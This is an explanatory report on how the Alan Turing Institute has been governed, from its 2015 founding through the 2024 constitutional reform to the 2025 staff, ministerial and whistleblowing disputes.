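# The Governance of the Alan Turing Institute: Charity Status, Trustees and University Partners

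## A charity founded by five universities and a research council, 2013 to 2022

The British government recognises the Alan Turing Institute as the country's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence. Five universities and a public research council founded it in 2015, and it is based in the British Library in London. It is an independent charity, but most of its money has come from the state. The long dispute over its governance arose because the founders appointed most of the board, while taxpayers covered a growing share of the costs and governments expected the institute to serve national ends. Reviewers working for its main funder criticised the arrangement in 2023, and within two years staff and a cabinet minister were pressing for a change of leadership.

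### A company that is also a charity

The institute is legally a company limited by guarantee, which means it has members instead of shareholders. Each member promises to contribute £1 towards its debts if it closes, according to its annual report for 2020–21 (Alan Turing Institute, 2021). Members vote at general meetings and can change the company's constitution, but the directors run the company. Because the company is also a charity, its directors are also its charity trustees.

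The institute began with six members, termed Founder Members in its documents. Five were universities: Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, University College London (UCL) and Warwick. The sixth was the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public research funder that has been part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) since 2018. Companies and other universities could pay the institute millions without becoming members.

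Two documents governed the relationship between the institute and its founders. The institute adopted its articles of association, the company's constitution, on 26 March 2015. The Charity Commission's *Governing document THE ALAN TURING INSTITUTE* gives the charitable object in the articles as furthering education for the public benefit in the data sciences, particularly through research, knowledge exchange and public engagement. The object does not name the government or the founders as beneficiaries. On 31 March 2015 the founders signed the joint venture agreement, a contract that set out who could appoint whom to the board. Together, the documents made the trustees responsible for governing the institute but reserved certain matters to the founders.

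Trustees control a charity's work "on behalf of its beneficiaries", according to *Trustees THE ALAN TURING INSTITUTE*, an entry in the Charity Commission's public register. Company law has a similar effect. Section 172 of the Companies Act 2006 requires directors to promote the company's success for the benefit of its members as a whole, but if the company exists for a purpose other than its members' benefit, they must pursue that purpose instead. The institute's annual reports use roughly the wording about members' benefit, which reads oddly for a charity whose members were five universities and a research council. Section 173 also requires directors to exercise independent judgment.

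Most of the institute's trustees owed their seats to an organisation with money at stake, but they had to act in the charity's interests. A professor appointed by Oxford could draw on his knowledge of the university but could not vote as its delegate. The same rule applied to an EPSRC official, even when the board was discussing an EPSRC grant. A funder may attach conditions to its money or stop paying, and trustees may accept those conditions, but only if they decide that doing so serves the charity's purposes. The institute required each trustee to declare interests on appointment and reviewed the register every year. In 2020–21 it also brought in a law firm to train the board on directors' duties and charitable purposes. Trustees are unpaid, although the chair was paid during this period.

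### From a letter to a joint venture

The idea came from the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the prime minister. In a letter of 7 June 2013 the council argued that the government should work with universities and industry to create a national centre for research on algorithms and the use of data science. George Osborne, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, announced £42 million for it in the budget of March 2014. EPSRC was responsible for setting it up. It chose the five universities based on international peer review and ran a separate process to find a building, in which the British Library was selected in December 2014.

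Sources differ on when the institute was established. Its annual reports date the signing of the joint venture agreement to March 2015. Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute gets down to work*, a news article from that summer, reports that the founders announced the agreement in March and sealed it in July, after which the institute was "fully constituted". The most likely explanation is that the legal steps took some months to finish. Open Charities' *The Alan Turing Institute*, a charity directory entry, gives 6 July 2015 as the date the institute registered as a charity. Its first director, the computer vision researcher Andrew Blake, was due to arrive from Microsoft in October.

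Computer Weekly reported that each university contributed £5 million. Together the universities supplied £25 million, about 37 per cent of the £67 million total, or roughly 7.5 per cent each. EPSRC supplied the other £42 million, about 63 per cent, from public money. The joint venture agreement gave each of the six founders the right to appoint one trustee, so the universities held five of the six founder seats.

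The bargain was less lopsided than it first appears, because EPSRC's £42 million consisted of £22 million for operating costs and £20 million for capital spending (EPSRC later let the institute use some of the capital to pay its rent). The universities promised £25 million, more than EPSRC's share of the operating costs, so in 2015 they could reasonably think they were paying for half of what the institute would actually do. The weakness of the arrangement was that the seats had no end date, even though the funding was planned for only five years.

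Board seats did not depend on money alone. The Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity concerned with engineering safety, gave £10 million in 2015, twice what any university gave, but the joint venture agreement reserved no place on the board for it.

### Six nominees and a chair

Under the board rules, as the Alan Turing Institute summarised them in 2021, each founder could appoint one trustee. The founders could also appoint an independent trustee as chair, and could remove that person, but only if all six agreed. The appointed trustees could add further independent trustees, keeping the total to an odd number where possible. Founder-appointed trustees always had to form a majority, and they could remove the independents. With six founders, this allowed at most five independent trustees on a board of eleven.

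The institute did not fill all five independent seats on its board for some years. Its 2020–21 report names all eleven people who served as trustees from April 2020. Four of them, all independents, joined on 1 August 2020: Nicola Blackwood, a former health minister; Vanessa Lawrence, who had run the national mapping agency; and two investors, Carina Namih and Hitesh Thakrar. The other seven were six founders' appointees and the independent chair. So in the spring of 2020, five years after the founding, the five university appointees could outvote the rest of the board by five to two. After August they had five of the eleven votes and needed at least one other trustee's vote for a majority.

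The six founder appointees of that time can be matched to their sponsors by employer. Frank Kelly was a Cambridge mathematician, Richard Kenway an Edinburgh physicist, Thomas Melham an Oxford computer scientist and Kerry Kirwan a senior manager at Warwick. Neil Viner worked for EPSRC. By elimination, Patrick Wolfe, a statistician, held the UCL seat. Not all of them had served from the start, since the Charity Commission dates Kelly's appointment to September 2017 and Kirwan's to April 2020. EPSRC sponsored a trustee while also being a member of the company and its principal funder.

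Howard Covington chaired the Alan Turing Institute from 2015 to 2022. He had been an investment banker at S.G. Warburg and then chief executive of New Star, a fund management company. Until 2017 he also chaired the management committee of the Isaac Newton Institute, a mathematics research institute in Cambridge. "Independent" in the agreement meant that no single founder had appointed him, not that he had to be independent of the founders as a group. The Turing Institute paid him £30,000 a year.

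Covington was due to finish in September 2021, after six years. The pandemic had hit university budgets and the institute did not know how the government would fund it after 2022, so the board asked the founders to keep him on. The decision had to be unanimous, and all six agreed to extend his term by up to two years, on condition that he would leave sooner if a suitable successor was found.

### What the veto was

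An independent panel wrote in EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024) that the joint venture agreement gave every board member a veto over decisions and involved the board in operational matters. The panel, which finished its report in December 2023, thought both were slowing the institute down.

The institute itself describes the agreement more narrowly. Its 2020–21 annual report contains one explicit unanimity rule, which concerns the chair, and the founders held that right as members of the company. The report also refers to other matters reserved for the founders' approval. Its account of the board's powers does not include a right for a single trustee to block an ordinary decision.

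The panel's version deserves some weight, because an annual report only summarises a contract, and the panel had worked through the institute's documents and interviewed Kelly, Kenway and Viner. But the panel may have confused the founders' rights with those of the people they appointed. In practice the difference may have been slight. If a university can refuse its consent as a member and has a trustee present when a proposal is first discussed, the other trustees will want to know early whether the university objects.

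Ordinary law would have given the founders considerable blocking power in any case. Changing a company's articles takes three-quarters of the votes that members cast. With six members and, by default, one vote each, any two could stop a change that came to a full vote. The contract that set out who appointed the trustees would have been harder still to change, because every party must usually agree unless the terms provide otherwise. UKRI's auditors, whose summary EPSRC published with the review, concluded that the institute would have to negotiate with its founders to update its constitutional documents. There is therefore good evidence for a veto over reform of the board, but the panel's statement is the only evidence that each trustee could veto everyday business.

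The evidence that the board involved itself in operational decisions is mixed. On paper, the executive team ran the institute from day to day, and the board met up to five times a year to set strategy and approve budgets. The board's "principal decisions" for 2020–21 included the universities' contributions and the lease on the offices, which most boards would expect to settle. The next year's list included more detailed matters, such as refurbishing a floor of the British Library offices and renewing membership of a diversity scheme run by the charity Stonewall (Alan Turing Institute, 2022). The board's pay committee also lacked full authority, so all the trustees had to ratify its recommendations. This fits the panel's picture of a board that handled business other boards delegate.

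### Eight more universities, without votes

On 1 April 2018 the institute signed five-year partnerships with eight more universities: Birmingham, Bristol, Exeter, Leeds, Manchester, Newcastle, Queen Mary University of London and Southampton. Each paid £1 million a year, the same rate the founding universities had been paying (£5 million over five years). Together, the eight new partners now paid more than the five founders.

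The partners did not become members of the company and gained no right to appoint a trustee. Three years later, the Alan Turing Institute still listed the same six members and the same rules for its board of trustees. The partners had a place on a University Partners Board, which advised the institute's director on research and on relations with universities. This board had no decision-making power and reported to the director, one level below the trustees.

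The institute passed a large part of its income back to universities as research grants. Its accounts list these grants by recipient, and the totals below are sums of those entries.

| Year to 31 March | Founding universities paid in | Grants to them | Partner universities paid in | Grants to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | £5.0m | £8.0m | £8.0m | £7.1m |
| 2021 | £1.6m | £5.2m | £4.8m | £3.1m |

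These figures are rough, because the accounts record the whole expected cost of a grant in the year of the award, even if the work runs for three years, and do not list Bristol separately. A separate note on dealings with the members puts the founders' awards lower, at £4.9 million and £4.1 million. In the first year the founding universities got back well over what they paid according to the table, or about the same amount according to the note. In the second year they got back far more than they paid by either measure. The partners as a group did less well, but the grants did not simply follow the votes. In 2019–20 Exeter, a partner, received £2.2 million, more than any founder except Warwick, while Newcastle received under £160,000 against the £1 million it paid.

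The pandemic then disrupted the universities' payments. The founders' original five-year grants ran out during 2020–21, and the board chose not to seek renewal on the old terms. From October 2020 it cut the contribution from £1 million to £300,000 for every university, whether founder or partner. Five of the eleven trustees at the time held their seats through universities that stood to save money, the kind of conflict that the register of interests existed to handle. The board twice extended the reduced rates, eventually to March 2023.

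EPSRC made up much of the shortfall. In 2020–21 it gave the institute £6 million for core running costs and another £7.3 million to deal with the effects of the pandemic. The institute had applied for the £7.3 million partly to replace what the universities were no longer paying. The founding universities' £1.6 million was less than 5 per cent of that year's income of £37.3 million. The following year, government grants made up £35 million of the institute's £51 million income, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history THE ALAN TURING INSTITUTE*. In 2015 the universities could justify their majority by a substantial payment, but by 2022 most of that payment was in the past.

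The founders made some concessions. At the annual general meeting of July 2021, they accepted a six-year limit on the terms of the trustees they appointed. They also let the board run the search for Covington's successor, although the Alan Turing Institute's constitutional documents reserved the choice of chair to the founders. The board held an open competition and picked Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business, who took over on 1 July 2022. The founders' appointees still had to make up a majority of the board.

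## The 2023 review and the new constitution, 2022 to 2024

Doug Gurr became chair in July 2022 after a career mostly in business. He had been president of Amazon China before running Amazon in Britain, and had earlier worked for the consultancy McKinsey and the supermarket chain Asda, according to the Museums Association's *Douglas Gurr appointed director of Natural History Museum* (2020). He had also held senior civil service posts and chaired the board of the Science Museum.

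The institute he took over was funded by one-year grants. In March 2023 it published a new strategy, Turing 2.0, which narrowed its research to three "grand challenges": defence and national security, the environment, and health. In June the board appointed Jean Innes as chief executive to succeed Adrian Smith. By then EPSRC had started a review to decide how much core funding the institute should get in future, and on what terms.

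### The panel and its evidence

Nick Jennings, vice-chancellor of Loughborough University, chaired the review panel. Two of its six other members worked for the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), a research agency of the Ministry of Defence. The rest came from the London School of Economics, Oxford Brookes University, the Department for Transport and an organisation named as UK Quantum. No panel member represented any of the thirteen universities that had paid for the institute.

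EPSRC called the panel independent, but it was more independent of the universities than of the institute's other backers. Dstl funded a research centre at the institute, according to the Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2023–24*. EPSRC was a founder with a trustee on the board, and Kedar Pandya, an EPSRC executive director, advised the panel and signed off its report for the funder. The panel still criticised EPSRC, writing that the one-year grants had been "detrimental" because they kept the institute from planning ahead.

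The panel worked from May to December 2023. The review that EPSRC published lists 61 interviewees, including institute staff, civil servants, companies such as Accenture and Roche, and academics in Britain and abroad. Four were trustees: Gurr, Frank Kelly, Richard Kenway and EPSRC's Neil Viner. None was a vice-chancellor of a founding university. The panel therefore probably heard the founders' case mainly from Kelly and Kenway, who as trustees owed their duty to the charity and not to Cambridge or Edinburgh. In September, three months before finishing the report, the panel gave Gurr and Innes its draft findings.

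### The argument against the founders' board

The panel blamed the trustees' vetoes and their part in operational decisions for making change slow and difficult. It said the founding universities had too much weight on the board compared with the rest of the field, which risked narrowing the range of views and made outsiders, especially academics, see the institute as closed to them. The panel saw little to justify this arrangement, since the founders no longer provided core funding. It argued that their earlier payments had been tied to the first round of public investment and gave them no claim over the next. It concluded that the governance had to "change fundamentally".

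The point about money is the strongest, because the accounts support it. The claim about slow decisions is harder to assess, since the published report gives no example of a decision that a trustee blocked or delayed. The board's link to the institute's reputation is also weaker than the panel implied. Some academics complained that the institute competed with universities for grants, which could happen under any board. Others struggled to work out whom to approach, which is a problem for managers to fix. The panel also heard conflicting evidence on whether a single university could have done the same research and whether the institute had neglected parts of the country.

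The panel then said that a national institute for AI should bring together experts from across the country, represent Britain abroad and have a defined role towards government. It should also be independent of "corporate or other vested interests". The panel took this to require a board that had a broader range of members and acted for the whole British research community, and on which "no one member has a veto". The panel admitted that it had not fully defined "national institute" and asked the government, UKRI and the institute to discuss it further.

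Under this standard, the panel wanted a board that was both more representative of the field and independent of it, two aims that are hard to reconcile. The trustees' duty, however, is to the institute's charitable object, which is wider than the interests of researchers. A board with seats for twenty universities would have been more representative than the old one, but not necessarily more independent.

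The panel also advised UKRI, the funder, not to use the institute's founding model again, "either for this Institute or elsewhere", without understanding the implications. It did not call the model a mistake, but it attributed some of the institute's early problems to the way it had been set up.

### Two audits with different verdicts

UKRI's auditors carried out two audits alongside the panel's work. The governance audit gave "moderate" assurance, which meant some improvements were needed. The auditors found "a good governance system in place" and a robust approach to risk. They wanted the trustees to state more clearly how much risk they would accept, and they wanted the institute to get outside strategic advice. The institute had chosen not to appoint an internal auditor to check its controls independently of management, a choice it reconsidered every year, but the auditors thought there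 was a case for having one. They also encouraged EPSRC to set out its reporting requirements more clearly, which they expected to ease "some tensions" between EPSRC and the institute.

The panel described the audits' key findings as similar to its own, which is only partly right for the governance audit. Both the auditors and the panel wanted the constitution renegotiated with the founders, but the auditors described a sound system with gaps, while the panel called for fundamental change. The auditors had checked whether committees, reports and controls worked, whereas the panel had asked who should be in charge.

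The funding audit was harsher and gave only "limited" assurance, for three reasons:

- Staff did not fill in timesheets consistently. For people who split their time between projects, the institute could not show that the salary costs it charged to UKRI matched the hours they had worked.
- The institute had no method for calculating the overheads and building costs that it added to grants. It used a flat rate, which EPSRC had accepted as a stopgap.
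- It recorded core spending when cash changed hands, not when it incurred the cost. EPSRC's own earlier guidance had told it to do so.

EPSRC therefore shared responsibility for two of the three problems. The auditors did not accuse anyone of misusing money in their published summary, and the institute's outside auditors had approved its 2022–23 accounts without reservation. But UKRI decided that, until the institute had fixed the problems, it would examine the institute's final spending statements more closely before paying the last instalment of any grant. The panel could not work out from the institute's documents how the core grant had been spent.

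### Four conditions and £100 million

The panel supported five more years of core funding, subject to four conditions. The most important was a revised constitution that moved control away from the founding universities. It was supposed to make the institute independent, but both the trustees and EPSRC, the funder, had to agree to it. The constitution had to be in place by the end of 2024, and preferably before EPSRC awarded any more core money.

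The other three conditions were due by March 2024. The institute had to explain what Turing 2.0 would involve and achieve. It also had to produce a plan for carrying out the strategy, with milestones, performance measures and a list of activities to close, and a five-year financial plan covering all its income and spending. EPSRC could release money before a condition was met if there was a clear timetable for meeting it.

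The panel set a minimum of £15 million a year, which it described as the current level of core funding. This figure probably combines the £10 million that EPSRC gave for running costs in 2023–24 and the £5 million it gave that year for environmental research using AI and digital twins (computer models of real systems).

Tony Blair, the former prime minister, and William Hague, the former Conservative leader, had recently proposed winding down the institute's functions because it had not kept Britain at the forefront of AI, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance 'not fit for purpose'* (2024). The government sided with the panel instead. The chancellor announced £100 million for the institute in the spring budget of 2024, and UKRI's *Review to shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* confirmed that EPSRC would deliver it. The grant started at £18 million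 for 2024–25 and was to rise by £1 million a year to £22 million in 2028–29, according to the Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025). That averages £20 million a year, a third more than the floor. The institute also had to undergo a review halfway through the five years.

Pandya wrote on 1 March 2024 that the changes the panel wanted were "either made or in train". The institute had revised its constitution by then.

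### What the new constitution changed

The institute's annual reports date both the revised articles and the revised joint venture agreement to 8 February 2024, about seven weeks after Jennings signed off the review. The Charity Commission gives 5 February for the articles, perhaps because the members approved them a few days before they took effect. The short interval suggests that the work was well under way before the panel reported. The board's governance review the previous year had already identified the constitution as an issue to address.

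The five universities and EPSRC remained the company's only members, its charitable object did not change, and the joint venture agreement stayed in force in its new form. The main changes were to the board. Each founder kept the right to one trustee, but could now only nominate a shortlist of people with the skills the board needed, and the board made the final choice. There had to be at least as many independent trustees as founders' nominees, whereas the old rules had guaranteed the founders a majority.

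The power to choose and remove the chair passed from the founders to the board, which appoints by a supermajority and can dismiss by a simple majority. The chair must be an independent trustee and has a casting vote in a tie, so the independent trustees win if they and the other trustees are equal in number and vote as blocs.

The individual veto, if trustees ever had one in the form the panel described, has almost certainly gone, although neither annual report mentions it. The board settles ties with a casting vote, which it could hardly do if any trustee could block ordinary business. The panel had also wanted no member to have a veto, and Innes wrote in her response to the review that the new documents met the requirements of EPSRC and the panel.

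As members of the company, the founders still have some reserved powers, which the Alan Turing Institute describes as broadly in line with company law. By default, the five universities together have enough votes to change the articles, and a simple majority of members can remove a director. The joint venture agreement may limit how they use these powers, and there is no sign that they have tried to use them. But if the five universities acted together, they could still put considerable pressure on the board.

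The trustees also dealt with the complaint that they were too involved in running the institute. In June 2024 they approved a new policy that delegated all day-to-day decisions to the chief executive, although the pay committee still had to refer some matters to the full board. The institute made less progress on outside advice. When the joint venture agreement changed, it stood down the committee that had advised its director on research and innovation. It had already suspended its board of international scientific advisers in 2021–22. Its report for 2024–25 lists one remaining advisory group, made up of strategic partners. The group included companies, charities and public bodies, among them the defence and security agencies, but no universities.

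### Why the founders agreed

The universities have left little public record of their views on the changes. The Alan Turing Institute reports that it agreed them with the members' representatives and that the members then approved them. The panel praised the founders' "immense contribution" in the early years, but its report does not record any argument they made for keeping their powers.

They had practical reasons to accept. EPSRC could withhold further core funding until the constitution changed, and without that money the institute would have struggled to pay its rent and central staff. Universities also benefited from the institute's grants to partner institutions, which made up a quarter of its £58 million expenditure in 2024–25. By giving up their majority on the board, the founders helped to secure five years of funding for the institute. They remained members, each with a right to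 nominate a trustee.

### A wider network without a vote

The new constitution gave no rights to any other university. The others had the Turing University Network, which the institute launched as a pilot in April 2023, just after the five-year contracts with the eight partner universities were due to end. According to the University of Aberdeen, the pilot's 36 members were existing university partners and universities that had won an earlier network development award. Another 29 joined that October after an open call, bringing the total to 65. The University of Oxford, a founder, also joined and welcomed the network as a way to make better connections across the field.

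Members mostly gain access to people and opportunities. The University of St Andrews' *St Andrews joins Turing University Network* lists fellowships, training for doctoral students, calls for research proposals, and "data study groups", short events where researchers work on problems set by outside organisations. In return, each university names a contact who passes on news from the institute and coordinates an annual report. It may also name an academic contact. This role is unpaid and might take a few days a year, according to the University of Portsmouth's *Could you be our academic liaison for the Turing University Network* (2023).

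Edinburgh Napier University's *ENU joins Turing University Network* goes further and promises a chance to influence the institute's "schemes, initiatives and direction". Any such influence would be informal, because the institute's constitution gives these universities neither a seat on the board nor a vote, and none of them mentions having either. The panel had complained that the founders were over-represented compared with everyone else. The reform transferred some of the founders' power to independent trustees but did not change the position of the other sixty universities in the network.

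### The board from 2023 to 2025

The board's membership changed more slowly than its rules. The table shows the number of trustees named in the institute's annual reports, grouped by who appointed or nominated them.

| Date | Universities | EPSRC | Independents, including the chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| February 2024 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| December 2024 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| May 2025 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
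| July 2025 | 4 | 0 | 5 |

Viner, the EPSRC trustee, and Nicola Blackwood, an independent trustee, left on 31 August 2023, during the review. Neither had been replaced when the new constitution took effect, and the universities' trustees then held five of the nine seats. They kept that majority for almost fifteen months under rules that were meant to end it, including the rest of 2024, when staff wrote letters complaining about the institute's leadership.

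EPSRC still had the right to a trustee but did not use it. Pandya attended as an adviser instead, which let the funder follow the board's discussions without a vote or a trustee's legal duties. This removed a conflict of interest, but it also left EPSRC, which paid most of the core costs, with less formal power on the board than Warwick.

The first appointments under the new rules came on 28 November 2024, when Jane Hillston replaced Kenway as Edinburgh's nominee and Anne Trefethen replaced Thomas Melham as Oxford's. They were the first university candidates who needed the board's approval. Geraint Rees, who had joined for UCL in October 2023, was the last trustee appointed directly by a founder. Kelly stayed until 30 April 2025, more than seven years after joining. The founders had accepted a six-year limit in 2021, but the rules allow exceptions when the board needs them.

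Kelly's departure left four independents and four founders' nominees, so Gurr's casting vote could settle a tie in the independents' favour. In June 2025 Sally Radwan joined as a fifth independent after an open recruitment process. The Alan Turing Institute says her appointment gave the independents parity with the founders' nominees, which is correct only if Cambridge's seat counts as filled. That seat was still vacant when Gurr signed the annual report in December 2025, so the independents had a majority of five to four.

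## Staff complaints, a minister's letter and the charity regulator, 2024 to March 2026

Staff first protested in large numbers in March 2024, when the new constitution was about a month old. About 180 of them signed a letter after the institute gave four senior posts to men. According to the business news site BusinessCloud, they questioned whether the leadership took inclusion seriously. *Alan Turing Institute faces toxic culture accusations* (Faragher, 2025) describes the letter more strongly, as a statement of no confidence in the leadership and its commitment to diversity. The institute had an average of 438 employees that year, so if all the signatories were employees, about two-fifths of the staff signed.

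The next dispute was about jobs and strategy. During 2024–25 the institute reviewed more than 100 research projects and decided to close, spin out or complete 78 that did not fit Turing 2.0. By late 2024 it was consulting on redundancies that affected about 140 of its roughly 440 staff. In December, 93 staff signed a letter declaring no confidence in the executive team and asking the board to act. The Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones told the House of Lords in May 2025 that the letter described a "catastrophic decline in trust" and questioned whether the institute was still viable (Parallel Parliament, *Science and Innovation*, 2025). Only half as many people signed as in March, but signing was also riskier with redundancies pending.

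The Alan Turing Institute's board stood by the executives. In their report for 2024–25, the trustees listed "continued support for, and constructive challenge of" the executive team among their principal decisions. Jean Innes stayed on as chief executive and the restructuring continued. The staff were asking the trustees to act against managers who were carrying out the trustees' own strategy, and EPSRC had made its funding conditional on a list of activities to close. But much of the complaint was about transparency and how managers were handling the cuts, which the board could have addressed without changing the strategy.

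Clement-Jones told the Lords that three of the four science and innovation directors had resigned, as had the chief technology officer, who left in May 2025 after seven months. Another peer, Lord Patel, asked what the government could do to make the governance work this time. Patrick Vallance, the science minister, replied that the institute was an independent charity. He said public funding nonetheless gave the government "a clear responsibility" to ensure it was well run, but did not explain what powers came with that responsibility.

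### Kyle's letter

In early July 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, wrote to Doug Gurr, the institute's chair, asking that it "prioritise defence, national security and sovereign capabilities" (Villegas, 2025, *Technology secretary demands national AI institute focus on defence*). Sovereign capabilities here means the ability to develop and run important AI systems without depending on other countries. Turing 2.0 had given health and the environment equal prominence with defence. Kyle now wanted the institute's other work "reoriented" to support the new focus, according to Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention*. He also asked for changes to the executive team so that its members had the background to lead the transition.

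Kyle acknowledged that the institute was independent, but argued that its reliance on public money made value for money "imperative". His position on funding had several parts:

- The institute should continue to receive the money it needed to carry out its reforms and deliver Turing 2.0.
- The government would maintain research funding from defence and national security at its current level for three years. It would also place more of its own defence and security staff in the institute.
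- The government might review the "longer-term funding arrangement" in 2026, and further investment would depend on "delivery of the vision" in the letter, as BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence* reported.
- The reforms should reduce the institute's dependence on government funding from 2026–27, according to Civil Society's *Commission assesses restructure concerns at Alan Turing Institute* (2025).

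Staff and several news reports described this as a threat to withdraw funding. That is a fair reading of the third point, but Kyle did not threaten to stop the current grant immediately, and EPSRC had already planned a review halfway through it. The demand for less dependence on public money is in some tension with the rest of the letter, since a government that pays less has less influence.

Two weeks later the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, called for the institute to be "dismantled and rebuilt from the ground up". It wanted an entirely new board, with priority given to leaders from AI, defence and start-ups, and a chief executive with defence experience. UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ‘ground up’, says think tank* (2025) reports that the think tank accused the institute of spreading itself too thin and ignoring defence and national security.

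The first criticism was similar to one in the 2023 review, but the charge about defence is hard to reconcile with the accounts. The institute runs its defence and security programme through a trading company, which brought in £14.4 million in 2024–25, more than a quarter of the group's £49 million income. Neither Kyle nor the think tank could impose the plan for a new board, because only the members, most of them universities, had the legal power to dismiss trustees against the board's wishes. Unless the constitution changed, creating a board of defence and start-up leaders would also have required the universities to nominate some of them.

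### What a minister can ask for

Alex Chalmers, an editor at Works in Progress magazine, pointed out in UnHerd (2025) that ministers have no direct power over the institute. They do not choose its chair or chief executive and have no formal role in its strategy. Chalmers argued that the real power lay with EPSRC, and that the law barred the government from interfering in funding decisions once it had approved UKRI's overall strategy.

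The law probably gave Kyle more room to influence the institute's core grant than Chalmers suggested. Under the Higher Education and Research Act 2017, the Secretary of State can direct how UKRI allocates its grant, but must have regard to the principle that decisions on individual research proposals are best made by evaluating their quality, for example through peer review. A core grant to an institute is not an individual research proposal in the usual sense. The government could also expand or cut the defence work it bought directly from the institute.

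A minister, like any funder, can therefore put conditions on money, and the trustees may accept conditions that serve the charity's purposes. The Charity Commission has long held that a charity must exist to pursue its own purposes and not to carry out the government's policies or directions. The trustees had at least three questions to settle after Kyle's letter.

One question was whether a defence institute would still fit the charitable object of furthering education in the data sciences. English law treats research as educational if it is useful and the charity intends to share the results. Much defence research meets that test, but secret work may not. Promoting the efficiency of the armed forces is a charitable purpose in its own right, but the institute's articles do not include it. The trustees have some flexibility because the trading company can take on contracts that the charity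 could not. However, the company made a surplus of only £0.3 million in 2024–25, so it was not a large source of money for the charity's other work. The more staff and attention the institute gave to defence, the more carefully the trustees would have to show that this work served education.

The trustees also had obligations to other funders. On 31 March 2025 the institute held £5.8 million that donors and partners had given for specific purposes, including health research funded by the drug company Roche and work on identity systems for the Gates Foundation. The trustees could not redirect this money to defence just because a minister wanted the institute to change the focus of its other work.

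The trustees also had to weigh the financial risk of refusing. EPSRC provided £20.3 million in 2024–25, about 41 per cent of the group's income. The institute had £11.1 million in free reserves and estimated that £9.2 million would cover six months of operating costs. At that rate, the reserves would have lasted about seven months if EPSRC had stopped paying and there had been no other income. Trustees may properly take such a risk into account, and it gave them a strong reason to cooperate even though Kyle could not give them orders.

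### The board's answer

Gurr and Innes published their reply on 15 August. They agreed to "step up" work on defence, national security and sovereign capabilities, and to build closer relationships with those communities "at executive and board level", according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to 'step up' defence work after government pressure* (2025). Work on health and the environment would continue where it supported the government's missions and the interests of private and philanthropic funders. On 14 August, Chalmers had reported that both leaders were telling staff they had no plans to change the institute's focus.

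Gurr's reply conceded much, but not all, of what Kyle wanted. Gurr wrote that defence should not be the "sole focus", and the BBC's *UK's Turing AI Institute responds to staff anger about defence focus* reported that the reply did not mention a change in the management team. He had also set up a senior working group of government officials and institute staff. The board then commissioned Blythe Crawford, a former Royal Air Force commodore, to advise on how the institute could best support the government's ambitions in defence, national security and intelligence. His recommendations were due in November.

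Taking expert advice is evidence that the trustees were exercising their own judgment. But the board asked Crawford how to support the government's ambitions, which gave him little scope to question whether it should. In the published passages of their reply, Gurr and Innes justified the change by citing "national need", the proper use of public funds and their duty as the national institute. These are reasonable considerations, but the legal test is whether the change furthers education in the data sciences. The board may have discussed this question in private.

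The government stressed the Alan Turing Institute's independence more when asked about closures and cancelled partnerships than when discussing its own priorities for the institute. Asked in September about progress under the £100 million grant, Vallance described Kyle's letter as "proposing" changes and said the government was working with UKRI and the institute to deliver the secretary of state's vision, according to a written answer published by Parallel Parliament. The next day he answered a question about how closing the public policy programme, whose two directors had resigned in July, would affect the institute's charitable mission. He replied that the institute was independent and was handling its consultations internally, as Parallel Parliament records. He gave a similar answer to a question about claims that universities were threatening legal action over cancelled partnerships.

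A department spokesperson made a more modest case for influence in Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025), saying it was fair for the government to have "some kind of input" because the institute relied heavily on public funding. Clement-Jones called near-exclusive attention to defence research "a perversion" of the institute's original mission, though he did not object to defence research itself. He also accused the government of using the defence focus as cover for "broader institutional failure". His first objection is partly a matter of degree, because the institute had always done some defence work but had not agreed to do only that. His second is stronger, because a new research focus would not resolve staff complaints about oversight and culture.

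### Innes resigns

Innes resigned on 27 August 2025, twelve days after the reply to Kyle. The institute announced her resignation on 4 September and began looking for a successor while she worked her notice. According to Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* (2025), she said the organisational transformation was concluding and it was "the right time for new leadership". The timing suggests that pressure from the government and staff played a part, but neither she nor the board gave that as the reason. Liz Kendall replaced Kyle in a reshuffle that September.

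Some staff wanted more people to leave. One employee told Times Higher Education that some board members and executives had been in post for years before Innes arrived, and that her departure alone would not fix the institute. Gurr and other leaders held a staff meeting after the announcement. The magazine reported that they first told staff that health and environment work might continue with money from outside government, then said that the institute had to concentrate on the government's priorities. They allegedly added that ministers were not interested in its work on digital society and policy. If this account is right, the leaders were judging the institute's work by whether it interested ministers, which is close to the limit of what a charity's trustees can accept.

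### Two whistleblowing complaints

While the board was preparing its answer to Kyle, a group of staff complained anonymously to the Charity Commission. They sent a copy to the BBC, explaining that they had withheld their names because of "a well-founded fear of retaliation". The complaint set out eight issues. The following allegations from it are public, mostly through BBC's *Staff fear UK's Turing AI Institute at risk of collapse*:

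- The leadership had misused public funds and made spending decisions without transparency, measurable results or evidence of oversight by the trustees.
- The institute was failing to deliver on its charitable mission.
- Poor delivery, unstable governance and a lack of transparency had alarmed public and private funders.
- Kyle's letter had set off "a crisis in governance", and the government might withdraw the £100 million grant, which could lead to the institute's collapse.
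- The board had presided over a culture of "fear and defensiveness".
- Staff had raised these concerns with the leadership, including Gurr, who had taken "no meaningful action".

The accounts bear on some of these claims. The institute would indeed have been in serious trouble without its core grant, but the trustees judged in December 2025 that it had enough money to continue for at least another year. Its auditors found no material uncertainty about that and gave the accounts a clean opinion. But the institute had overclaimed £837,579 from EPSRC on another grant in 2023–24. It had to correct the previous year's figures and repaid the money in September 2025. The overclaim supports the complaint that financial oversight was weak, especially since UKRI's auditors had criticised the institute's grant records in 2023, though it is not evidence that anyone misused money.

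There is less public evidence about the internal culture. The two staff letters show that distrust was widespread, but not whether managers retaliated against anyone. Chalmers thought the complainants were aggrieved mainly because the institute had cut their projects and put their jobs at risk. That may explain why some of them complained, but it does not make their claims about spending or oversight untrue.

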